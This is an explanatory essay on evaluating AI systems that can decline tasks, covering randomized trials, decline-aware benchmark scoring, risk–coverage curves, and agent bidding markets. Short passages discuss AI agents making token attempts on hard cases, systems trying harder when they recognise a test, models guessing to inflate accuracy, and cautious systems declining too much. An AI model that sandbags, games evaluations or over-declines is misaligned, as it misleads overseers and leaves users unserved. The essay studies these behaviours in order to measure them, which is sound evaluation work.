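In an invented trial, an operator randomly assigns 600 hard support cases, 200 to each arm.

| Arm | Cases the system attempted | Solved by the system | Solved by staff | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 0 | 0 | 140 | 140 (70%) |
| System free to decline | 80 | 48 | 78 | 126 (63%) |
| System unable to decline | 200 | 90 | 0 | 90 (45%) |

The system that was free to decline turned down 120 cases, which went late to staff. Its arm solved 63% of all assigned cases, compared with 70% for staff alone, so the intention-to-treat difference is −7 percentage points. The 95% margin on that difference is

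1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.63 × 0.37 / 200) = 9.2 points

The true difference could therefore plausibly be anywhere from −16 to +2 points. Even an operator willing to accept a loss of up to 10 points to free staff for other work can't yet conclude that the loss is within that limit.

If the true difference is 7 points, a trial of this size has only about a one in three chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, the operator needs

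cases per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.63 × 0.37) / 0.07²

which is about 710. Stratifying helps only a little. If half the cases were of a type that both arms solved 30 points more often than the other type, comparing within types would cut the margin from 9.2 to 8.7 points.

The option to decline raised the share of cases solved from 45% to 63%, but only because staff handled the declined cases. Without them, the system would have solved only 48 of the 200 cases (24%) in the arm where it could decline, and users would have been better off with a system that attempted every case.

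The arm without the option to decline directly estimates the counterfactual success rate on hard cases at 45%, with a margin of 7 points. This estimate needs no acceptance probabilities and no assumption about missing outcomes. If the system does equally well in both arms on the cases it would accept, the results also imply that it would have solved 42 of the 120 declined cases (90 successes in this arm minus 48 in the other), or 35%, with a margin of about 14 points. An audit of 120 declined cases would have a margin of about 8.5 points and require fewer forced attempts, so an audit is the better choice when the log identifies the declined cases reliably.

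### Why the accepted cases are not enough

Comparing the system's 60% on the cases it accepted (48 out of 80) with the staff's 70% loses the benefit of random assignment, because the system chose those 80 cases while the staff's 200 include every kind of hard case.

Counting only the cases the system accepts can even favour the wrong arm. Suppose a more cautious version accepts only 20 of its 200 cases and solves 18. Its 90% success rate is well above the staff's 70%. But if staff then solve 65% of the 180 cases it declined, the arm's total is 135 out of 200, or 67.5%, which is lower than if staff had handled every case.

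*Better Together* (2025) randomly assigned 34,493 job applicants either to go directly to a recruiter or to be invited to an AI interview first. Only 25% of the 25,536 people in the AI arm completed the interview. The other 19,133 stayed in that arm, and recruiters could still shortlist them. If the researchers had dropped them, they would have compared applicants willing to sit an extra interview with a group that included both willing and unwilling applicants. The researchers expected many people to drop out, so they assigned more to the AI arm.

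An evaluator can sometimes find the right comparison group by having the system make its accept-or-decline decision on the staff arm's cases too, without acting on it. Suppose it would have accepted 80 of them, and staff solved 62 of those. The system's 60% is then compared with the staff's 77.5%, a difference of −17.5 points with a margin of error of about 14. This works if the system decides before it starts work. An agent that gives up midway would have to attempt the staff's cases as well, offline.

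### The effect on the cases the system took

Without such a replay, an evaluator can sometimes work out the effect on accepted cases from the totals:

effect on cases taken = difference in success rates / difference in the share of cases the system took

In the invented trial, the system took 40% of the cases in its arm and none in the staff arm, so the effect is −7 / 0.40, or −17.5 points. Economists call this a *local average treatment effect*. The margin of error grows by the same factor, from 9.2 points to about 23, so dividing cannot make an inconclusive trial conclusive.

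The formula assumes that declined cases end up exactly as they would have in the staff arm, so the whole difference between the arms comes from the cases the system took. That is doubtful here because the declined cases reached staff late. Staff solved 78 of those 120 cases. Suppose they would have solved 88 if they had received them at once. Delay then accounts for 10 of the 14 cases by which the arms differ, and the system's own work accounts for the other four. The true effect on the 80 cases it took is −4 / 80, or −5 points.

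Evidence from Alibaba suggests that late handoffs can do this kind of damage. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on an August 2024 trial that randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers either to supervise an AI agent or to work without it. The agent handled only chats that Alibaba classified as standard. Alibaba classified chats the same way in both groups, so the researchers could compare all standard chats, whether or not the agent finished them. With the agent, these chats were 16.8% shorter and customers were about as likely to contact Alibaba again within a week, but ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

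A person took over 65% of the 11,069 chats the agent started. When an algorithm handed over a chat because the problem exceeded the agent's abilities, ratings and repeat contacts were about the same as in similar chats that workers had handled alone. When it did so because the customer was frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower and repeat contacts 6 percentage points higher. Those handoffs came later in the conversation, and the workers who took over replied more slowly and sent fewer messages.

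These comparisons by type of handoff are weaker than the main one because, although the researchers matched each chat to a similar one in the control group, nobody knows which control customers the agent would have frustrated. Some of the frustrated customers may have been hard to please whoever served them.

The Alibaba trial also randomized workers rather than cases, and gave the agent only standard chats. In the hiring experiment, it was the applicants who dropped out. Neither trial randomly assigned individual hard cases to an AI system that was free to hand them off.

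A trial of job counselling in France came closer to meeting the formula's assumption. *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers* (Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand, 2014) covers 43,977 people at risk of long-term unemployment. In 2007, caseworkers used a computer program to assign each of them at random to intensive counselling from the public employment agency, similar counselling from a private contractor, or the standard service, which was the control. The providers could not choose their clients before the draw. Anyone who refused a place, failed to show up or proved ineligible went back to the standard service.

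After six months, 23.0% of the control group had left the unemployment register for a job. Assignment to the public programme raised this by 3.2 points and assignment to the private one by 1.8. The difference between the two effects could easily be chance. Of the people assigned to the private programme, 42.8% entered it, compared with 32.1% for the public one. Another 2.9% of the control group got into the private programme, mostly because contractors pressed the agency for more clients. Dividing 1.8 by the difference in entry rates (42.8% − 2.9%) gives an effect of 4.5 points on those who entered. The effect for the public programme was 10.2 points.

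Even here, the assumption may not hold exactly. Behaghel and colleagues mention mixed evidence from other programmes that merely being assigned to one can make people leave unemployment sooner.

### Taking a case without working on it

The private contractors in France had a reason to enrol people and then do little for them, a practice economists call *parking*. They received 30% of the maximum fee when a client signed up and the rest if the client found a job and kept it. A client who would have found work anyway earned them the full fee with little effort.

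Behaghel and colleagues tested for parking by estimating each person's employability with a model fitted to the control group's results, so the measure did not depend on the providers' judgment. People who entered the private programme were about as employable as the control group, so the contractors had not selected the easiest clients. But the private programme's benefit shrank by about 5 points for each standard deviation of employability, while the public programme's did not. This difference is consistent with parking, although the researchers also suspect that some contractors had not mastered the work.

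An AI support agent that is randomly assigned a hard case can still make only a token attempt at it. Intention-to-treat analysis counts the poor result but doesn't reveal the cause. The evaluator should record the effort spent on each case, such as messages, tool calls and working time, and compare it across levels of difficulty. In the arm where the system cannot decline, a token attempt counts as a failure. Trial cases should also look like ordinary ones, so that the system can't recognize them and try harder.

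### Recorded success compared with measured benefit

A randomized trial can also test whether a provider's usual performance measures reflect the good it does. The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) funded training for disadvantaged Americans and gave training centres extra money if their trainees met targets for jobs and wages soon after leaving. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, point out that these targets did not account for how trainees would have done without the programme. Centres could meet them by *cream skimming*, which means choosing people likely to meet the short-term targets over those who would gain most in the long run. Officials still had practical reasons to use such targets, because measuring true gains takes years and requires a comparison group.

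The National JTPA Study provided that comparison group. At 16 centres, it randomly assigned accepted applicants either to a group with access to the programme or to a control group that had to wait 18 months. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, used the results to test the official measures:

1. They sorted adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by facts recorded at assignment, such as education and time since last job.
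2. They estimated each subgroup's gain by comparing its treatment and control members.
3. They divided that gain by the share who enrolled, because 41% of men and 37% of women in the treatment group had dropped out.
4. They checked whether subgroups that did well on the official measures also had larger gains.

No measure explained more than about 12% of the variation in gains between subgroups. Among women, each extra dollar in a subgroup's average hourly wage on leaving the programme was associated with a $578 smaller gain in earnings over 18 months. Measures based on employment did somewhat better for men.

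The estimated gains were imprecise, and noise alone would keep the explained share low. So the results are better evidence that the measures were uninformative than that they were negatively related to the gains. Heckman and colleagues review six other studies, of which four reached similar conclusions and two had mixed results. A buyer who sees an AI system's high recorded success rate has the same kind of evidence that JTPA officials had, and has no control group to check it against.

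The study also had a gap that an AI trial can avoid. The centres accepted applicants before the random assignment, so the experiment measured nothing about the people they had turned away. At the centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, only about a third of applicants reached the random assignment. An evaluator who randomized only the cases an AI system had accepted would likewise learn nothing about the ones it declined.

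The 16 centres were also not a random sample. The organizers tried to select centres at random, but too many refused, so they had to rely on volunteers. According to Heckman and Smith (2000), in *The Sensitivity of Experimental Impact Estimates*, the study found that training reduced young men's earnings, and its findings on youth training led to large budget cuts, even though the programme had more than 600 centres.

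### Randomizing users

If the same person sends several cases, it is usually better to randomly assign the person to one arm than to assign each case separately. A customer whose first problem went to staff may ask for staff again when the second goes to the AI system. The system may also retain earlier conversations or learn from staff replies in another arm.

As in an audit, several cases from one user tell the evaluator less than the same number from different users. Assigning users therefore multiplies the number of cases needed by

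1 + (cases per user − 1) × correlation between outcomes for the same user

If each user contributes three cases and the correlation between cases from the same user is 0.2, the required sample grows by a factor of 1.4. Each arm then needs 994 cases instead of 710, from about 331 users.

Results should then be reported per assigned user, because users who are refused may stop asking. Suppose 100 users in the AI arm send 300 cases and get 189 solved, while 100 users in the staff arm send 360 and get 216 solved. The AI arm has the higher success rate per case, 63% against 60%, but fewer problems solved per user, 1.89 against 2.16. The success rate per case leaves out the problems that users in the AI arm stopped sending.

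### When the arms share staff

In the invented trial, staff receive 200 cases from their own arm and 120 that the system declined. If the same people handle both, the declined cases can slow down work on the others. Suppose the extra work reduces the number of their own cases that staff solve from 140 to 132. The measured difference then shrinks from −7 points to −3 because the staff arm did worse.

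Adding cases can make this worse. In *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024) model trials in which part of the treatment is help from a limited number of staff. If the number of staff stays fixed, the measured effect shrinks once enrolment passes a certain point, because people wait longer for help. The chance of detecting the effect first rises with enrolment and then falls. In the invented trial, going from 200 to 710 cases per arm would raise the staff's load from 320 cases to 1,136. If staff had to handle these in the same few weeks, the larger trial could be less likely to detect the effect than the formula predicts. The operator can run the trial for longer at the original pace, or add staff in proportion.

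Giving each arm its own staff prevents the arms from slowing each other down. The waiting times should still resemble those the operator expects after the trial, and Boutilier and colleagues recommend reporting the level of service alongside the results. The same system might do badly when its declined cases wait two days but well when they wait ten minutes.

Sharing staff can also help other users. At Alibaba, workers who supervised the agent still handled nonstandard chats themselves. Those chats became 1.8% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers could give them more attention. A trial that measured only the agent's chats would have missed this benefit.

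Staff may also receive a different mix of cases once an AI system takes some of them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment in which a chatbot screened out uninterested customers. Less skilled salespeople then took longer per customer, because the customers who reached them were harder to deal with. In the invented trial, staff solved 65% of the cases that the system declined and 70% of those in their own arm. Delay or harder cases could explain that gap, so the evaluator shouldn't take it as evidence that staff did worse work.

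### When random assignment is defensible

Random assignment is easiest to justify when nobody knows which option is better for users and everyone can still get help. The control group in the French trial kept the standard service, but the control group in the JTPA study had to go without the programme for 18 months. If there are too few staff to handle every hard case, a lottery is also a reasonable way to decide which users get a person, and arguably fairer than letting the system choose.

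The arm in which the system cannot decline is the hardest to justify in live use, for the same reasons that limit forced-acceptance audits. In the invented trial, it solved 50 fewer cases than the staff arm. If an audit has already shown that the system fails most of the cases it declines, the operator has no real doubt about which arm is better and should run the no-decline arm offline on copies of the cases.

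As in an audit, users should consent before the random draw. In a trial, this also keeps the arms comparable, because users who learn their arm before consenting may refuse the AI system more often than they refuse staff. If a user later asks for a person, the evaluator records the request and its outcome but keeps the case in its original arm.

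## Scoring coverage together with accuracy

A trial can count what staff did with the cases a system declined. A benchmark usually has no staff to take over, so its designers have to decide how many points a decline is worth, and that choice can change which system ranks higher.

### Two systems on 100 questions

Suppose two systems receive the same 100 questions. System A answers 60 of them, 54 correctly and 6 wrongly. System B answers 95, 70 correctly and 25 wrongly.

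| Score | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | answered / offered | 60% | 95% |
| Recorded accuracy | correct / answered | 90% | 73.7% |
| Declines counted as failures | correct / offered | 54% | 70% |
| Penalty of 0.5 per wrong answer | correct − 0.5 × wrong | 51 | 57.5 |
| Penalty of 1 | correct − wrong | 48 | 45 |
| Penalty of 3 | correct − 3 × wrong | 36 | −5 |

A has the higher recorded accuracy, but B gives more correct answers in total. The third row divides correct answers by all offered questions, so guessing can never lower a system's score. If A's 40 declined questions each had four options and A guessed at random, it would get about 10 right and 30 wrong, and its score would rise from 54% to about 64%.

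Most benchmarks score this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten popular ones and found that nine gave no credit for declining, while the tenth gave partial credit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined.

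Subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer makes guessing risky. With a penalty of L, A and B tie when

54 − 6L = 70 − 25L

which gives L = 16/19, or about 0.84. Below that penalty B leads, and above it A does. Compared with A, B gave 35 more answers, of which 16 more were correct and 19 more were wrong. A buyer should prefer B only if a wrong answer does less than 0.84 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

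### The confidence threshold that a penalty implies

Suppose a system has a chance p of answering a question correctly. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L and declining scores 0. Answering has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), which is above zero when

p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 favours answering only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. A and B tie at the penalty where the threshold is about 46%, which is B's 16 extra correct answers divided by its 35 extra answers.

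A designer who starts from a threshold t can calculate the penalty as t / (1 − t). (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 article.)

These thresholds apply when the user gets nothing if the system declines. If staff would solve the task 90% of the time, and their mistakes do as much harm as the system's, the threshold is 90% whatever the penalty for a wrong answer.

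Instead of penalizing errors, a benchmark can give 1 point for a correct answer, t for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, where t is the threshold. At any single threshold, this ranks systems in the same order as the penalty does, but averaging over several thresholds can change the ranking. Suppose A and B are scored at thresholds of 0%, 25%, 50% and 90%, and each system's answers stay the same throughout. On the penalty scale, A averages 38.5 and B averages 5.4, mostly because B loses 225 points for its 25 errors at the 90% threshold. On the other scale, B is ahead, with 72.1 to A's 70.5. A benchmark that reports one average should therefore also publish the score at each threshold.

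### Risk–coverage curves

A *risk–coverage curve* shows how a system with adjustable confidence performs at every level of coverage, whereas a single score describes only one level. To draw the curve, the evaluator ranks the cases by the system's confidence, keeps the most confident ones, and calculates the share of failures among them. This share, the *selective risk*, equals one minus the recorded success rate. The evaluator then repeats the calculation with more and more cases included.

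Suppose an evaluator has A attempt its 40 declined questions offline, and A gets 14 of them right.

| Questions kept, most confident first | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 60 | 6 | 10% |
| 80 | 16 | 20% |
| 100 | 32 | 32% |

The *area under the curve* is the average risk across coverage levels, so lower is better. It is 12.9% for these five levels, though evaluators usually average over every possible cutoff. If A's confidence were pure noise, the risk at every level, and therefore the area, would be about 32%. If A ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the area would be 9.4%, the lowest possible. The area depends on how many questions the system answers correctly as well as on how well it ranks them. Subtracting the lowest possible area, which leaves 3.5 points here, gives a better measure of the ranking alone.

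An average over all coverage levels also includes some that nobody would use. An operator who plans to run at 60% coverage should compare systems at 60%. If only 4 of B's 60 most confident answers are wrong, B's risk at that coverage is 6.7%, compared with 10% for A. A's higher recorded accuracy in the first table would then come entirely from answering fewer questions.

The last point on the curve is the failure rate at full coverage, so calculating it requires an outcome for every declined case. For the invented log of 10,000 tasks, the curve stops at 70% coverage, where the risk is 5%. An evaluator who calculates the area under the curve from accepted cases alone leaves out the part where a cautious system probably does worst.

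Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, avoided this gap by having the model Qwen3-14B answer every question before deciding which answers to show. They compared two ways of deciding. One used the model's own judgment of whether its answer was true, adjusted to match observed accuracy. The other used a separate selector trained on 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked correct or incorrect. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 100 questions, that is about 26 correct answers instead of 16, with between 4 and 5 wrong answers in both cases. The selector is therefore better whatever the penalty for a wrong answer, and the whole gain came from better selection because both methods chose from the same answers.

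The result only partly held on NQ-Open, a second set of questions. The selector still scored higher than the model's own judgment, but lower than a system that always declined. Terven and colleagues had trained and adjusted the selector only on TriviaQA, so an operator who moves a selector to a new kind of work should redraw its curve for that work.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, adopted a penalty of 1 for AA-Omniscience, which it launched in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how it works. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer without search or other tools, under an instruction to answer only if confident. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score is

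100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

so it runs from −100 to 100, and declining carries no penalty.

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. According to the launch post, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), these were Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and taken fourth place. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but note that no real model came close to declining everything, since the most cautious one still attempted 42% of the questions. The other 33 models could still be useful, but on these questions they gave at least as many wrong answers as correct ones, which matters most to a user who can't check them.

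Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their scores differed by about 10 points because GPT-5 gave more wrong answers. The hallucination rate is the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers, as opposed to partial answers or declines. It was 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5, so Grok 4 was wrong on about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%.

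The hallucination rate is easy to misread on its own because a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at launch, 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% wrongly, for a score of about −6. Kili Technology's *Kimi K3's Benchmarks and Hallucinations* describes a similar case. Cohere's Command A+ had a hallucination rate of 14% and an accuracy of 9%, which implies that it also gave more wrong answers than correct ones.

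In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a new version of AA-Omniscience and renamed the main measure Net Score. The company also removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists a different leader for each measure.

| Measure | Leader | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Net Score | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 54 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max, Default Fallback) | 68% |
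| Hallucination rate, lower is better | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 4% |

The same Claude model ranks third on Net Score with 46, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. A model that declined everything would rank far from the top on this measure.

These figures show how the ranking depends on the penalty. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, so it must have answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and about 22% wrongly. The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.5, as A and B do at 0.84. A user who loses less than half as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a correct one should prefer the Claude model, although it ranks lower.

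Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate of wrong answers, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three on Net Score. With so few wrong answers, a score no higher than 46 means it answered at most about half of the questions correctly and declined or only partly answered most of the rest.

### Telling the model what a mistake costs

A penalty of 1 suits users who want an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Someone checking a drug dose would want a higher confidence threshold, and someone brainstorming a lower one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes adding a *confidence target* to each question. This is an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 75% confident, and it states the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know".

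Kalai and his co-authors argue that when the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, model developers must choose a trade-off between guessing and abstaining that no single model can get right for everyone. If the question states the penalty, one model can be best at every confidence threshold, because it can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. The threshold doesn't have to match real-world harm exactly, because all models work under the same stated rule. Kalai and his co-authors want stated thresholds in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench for software repairs. They expect a separate hallucination test to have little effect while most other tests still reward guessing.

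Kalai and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 with four models on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They asked whether a benchmark would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. The table shows the results for GPT-5.

| Scoring rule | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, rule not stated | 0.49 | 0.42 |
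| Penalty of 1, rule not stated | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Accuracy, rule stated | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Penalty of 1, rule stated | 0.18 | 0.30 |

When the prompt didn't state the rule, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of the questions to 14%, but it also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer judged on accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the rule, the safeguard improved the score both with and without a penalty. The other three models showed the same pattern. However, the accuracy comparison slightly favors the safeguard, because when there was no penalty, the researchers changed it so that the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining. A developer would also have to build in that switch.

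At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero even though the prompt stated the rule, so declining everything would have scored higher. Stating the penalty for an error doesn't help a model that overestimates its chance of being right. Mohamadi and colleagues similarly found that the penalties they stated barely changed how often most models declined.

Training may not fix this easily. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier method, which trained models on targets in the prompt, failed to make them behave differently for different targets. The paper offers its own training method for the same purpose. It also points out that training with one fixed penalty builds in an attitude to risk that users can't change.

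Confidence targets are open to good objections even if models learn to follow them. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. A model could follow stated targets perfectly and still guess too much when none is given. They also concede that sorting responses into correct, wrong and declined leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912, but check". The 2025 paper adds that the scheme treats all errors as equally bad.

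Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, supports changing the benchmarks but considers it insufficient, partly because it doesn't settle product decisions. A company that sells medical software, for example, still has to decide how harmful a wrong answer would be to its users. He would also exclude safety refusals from the score. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may be able to answer correctly, so counting the refusal as uncertainty would confuse two reasons for declining. He thinks benchmarks should report how often models decline alongside the score and check whether their confidence matches their results.

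Errors in the benchmark can also distort scores. Ravikumar cites an audit that found mistakes in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. A model that declines a question because every option is wrong deserves credit, but under a stated target it scores lower than a model that picks the option wrongly marked as correct.

### Agents that bid for work

An agent that can choose jobs has to predict its own success before it starts. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested six models on 93 software repairs from SWE-bench Lite. For each task, the model estimated its chance of success and the number of tokens it would need. The study then compared these estimates with the results of attempts at every task, including any the model would have declined.

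| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Share of auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% |

The last column comes from a simulated auction. For each task, the simulation drew a price between $0 and $1 at random and gave the model the job if its bid was below that price. The model earned the price if it succeeded and lost $2 if it failed, and paid for its tokens either way. Its bid was the price at which it expected to break even:

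bid = (token cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p

where p is its stated chance of success. Even with free tokens, the bid falls below $1 only if p is above two thirds. GPT-5.2's average was 63.2%, so it priced itself out of nearly every job and earned $0.006 per task. With perfect knowledge of which tasks it could solve, it would have earned $0.385. Merely assuming its true average of 80.6% for every task would have led it to bid about 48 cents, win about half of the jobs and earn about 11 cents per task before token costs.

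Gemini 3 Pro Preview was overconfident, bid low, and had the highest reported profit, at $0.303 per task. That profit is hard to reconcile with the $2 penalty for each failed job. If Gemini failed about a fifth of the jobs it won, it would have received no more than about 40 cents per task and lost about 33 cents to penalties, leaving a profit of less than 10 cents. This auction is therefore not good evidence that overconfidence is profitable.

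GPT-5.2 may also have seemed underconfident because the prompt specified completing the task "in one attempt", whereas the actual success rates come from runs in which models could test and revise their work. When each attempt allowed only a single patch and no testing, GPT-5.2 solved 24 of 50 tasks (48%), even with a second attempt after a failure. Its stated confidence of 63.2% falls between that rate and its success rate in the runs with testing. Designers of benchmarks that score predictions should therefore tell the model what tools and time it will have.

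Fradkin and Krishnan also gave each model a summary of its past success rate and typical overconfidence or underconfidence. The models' predictions improved, but average profit stayed almost the same ($0.082 per task, compared with $0.085). With the summary, the models could roughly estimate their average success rate but still could not predict which tasks they would fail.

In a live test, the six models bid for 50 tasks, and a scoring rule assigned each task to the best bidder. If that model failed, a different one took over. This market solved 29 tasks, five more than GPT-5.2 working alone under the same restrictions. The difference could easily be chance, and a rerun of the market solved only 23. When a single model assigned the work instead of the bidding process, the system solved 27. Every score is out of the same 50 tasks, so a system could not improve its score by leaving tasks unassigned.

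In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a larger market in which 25 agents, based on five models, both post tasks and bid for them. The tasks come from a pool of 234, and each contract covers ten similar units of work. An agent that posts a task chooses among sealed bids, inspects the finished work and pays between half and all of the agreed price. If nobody bids for a task, its reward rises until someone accepts.

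Net value per completed task, after computing costs, was 1.58 times as high in this market as in a version where agents did their own tasks, and the completed work was also better. However, about 14% of adequate work earned less than 95% of the agreed price, and for work of middling quality, payment was only weakly related to quality. An agent's income in such a market is therefore a noisy measure of its skill.

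The measures of quality and value cover only completed tasks, as a recorded success rate does. Judging coverage also requires the share of posted tasks that agents completed and how long the unpopular ones waited. The rising reward also helps evaluation, because it produces outcomes for tasks that every agent had passed over. But those outcomes describe only the agent that finally accepted, and a higher reward may also make it work harder or choose a more expensive model. An operator could raise the reward on a random sample of neglected tasks and compare them with the rest to learn more about what agents had been avoiding.

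### Skipped forecasts and fallback models

Forecasting tournaments have to score people who skip questions. A tournament that uses the Brier score can't give zero for a skipped question, because zero is the score of a perfect forecast. Averaging over only the answered questions doesn't work well either, because it favours people who choose easy ones.

Suppose Ana forecasts only ten easy questions, with an average Brier score of 0.05, while the other forecasters average 0.06. Ben forecasts the same ten with an average of 0.04, and also ten hard ones with an average of 0.20, where the others average 0.24. Ana appears better because her overall average is 0.05 and Ben's is 0.12, but Ben did better than Ana on the easy questions and better than the other forecasters on the hard ones.

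Scoring each forecast against other people's forecasts on the same question fixes this. Ana's total advantage is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and Ben's is 10 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.6. A skipped question can now count as zero, meaning no better or worse than the others. The forecasting platform Metaculus has ranked tournament entrants by their total relative scores, though with a logarithmic score. Forecasters can still gain by skipping questions on which they expect to do worse than others, but no longer by skipping questions that are hard for everyone. An AI benchmark could do the same by comparing each answer with the average result of other models on that question.

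Scoring is also difficult when a second model answers requests that the first one declines. Artificial Analysis labels several Claude entries "Default Fallback", which presumably means that another model handles the requests the main model declines. The leaderboard doesn't define the label or explain how it scores a question passed to the second model.

Counting handoffs as answers or as declines can change the scores. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions, 70 correctly and 20 wrongly, and hands the other 10 to a fallback model that gets 6 right and 4 wrong. The pair has a net score (correct minus wrong answers) of 52 and an accuracy of 76%. If the benchmark treats the ten handoffs as declines, the first model has a net score of 50 and an accuracy of 70%. A customer needs the pair's score, while a researcher comparing individual models needs the first model's own results and the share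 of questions it handed over. Handoffs may be too rare to make much difference on ordinary factual questions, but they might be common enough to matter on questions about biology or computer security.

### How the declined questions would have turned out

None of these scores depends on what a system would have done with the questions it declined. A's counterfactual success rate could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, and B's from 70% to 75%, without changing any number in the first table. A buyer can use the penalty score to judge which system is more useful as it currently behaves, but not which would do better without the option to decline.

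Making the system attempt declined tasks offline can supply the missing results, and the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues includes a run that comes close to this. With no scoring instructions in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 37% of the questions correctly and 30% wrongly, and declined the remaining third. When told that only correct answers counted and that it should guess if unsure, it answered 46% correctly. If its other answers stayed the same, it got about 27% of the previously declined questions right. GPT-5 declined only about 7% of the questions without these instructions, and its accuracy rose by one point with them.

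The instruction may also have changed answers that Opus 4.5 would have given anyway, so the 27% is approximate. Grading the two runs question by question would give a better estimate. With one more run, a benchmark could publish this estimate next to the penalty score.
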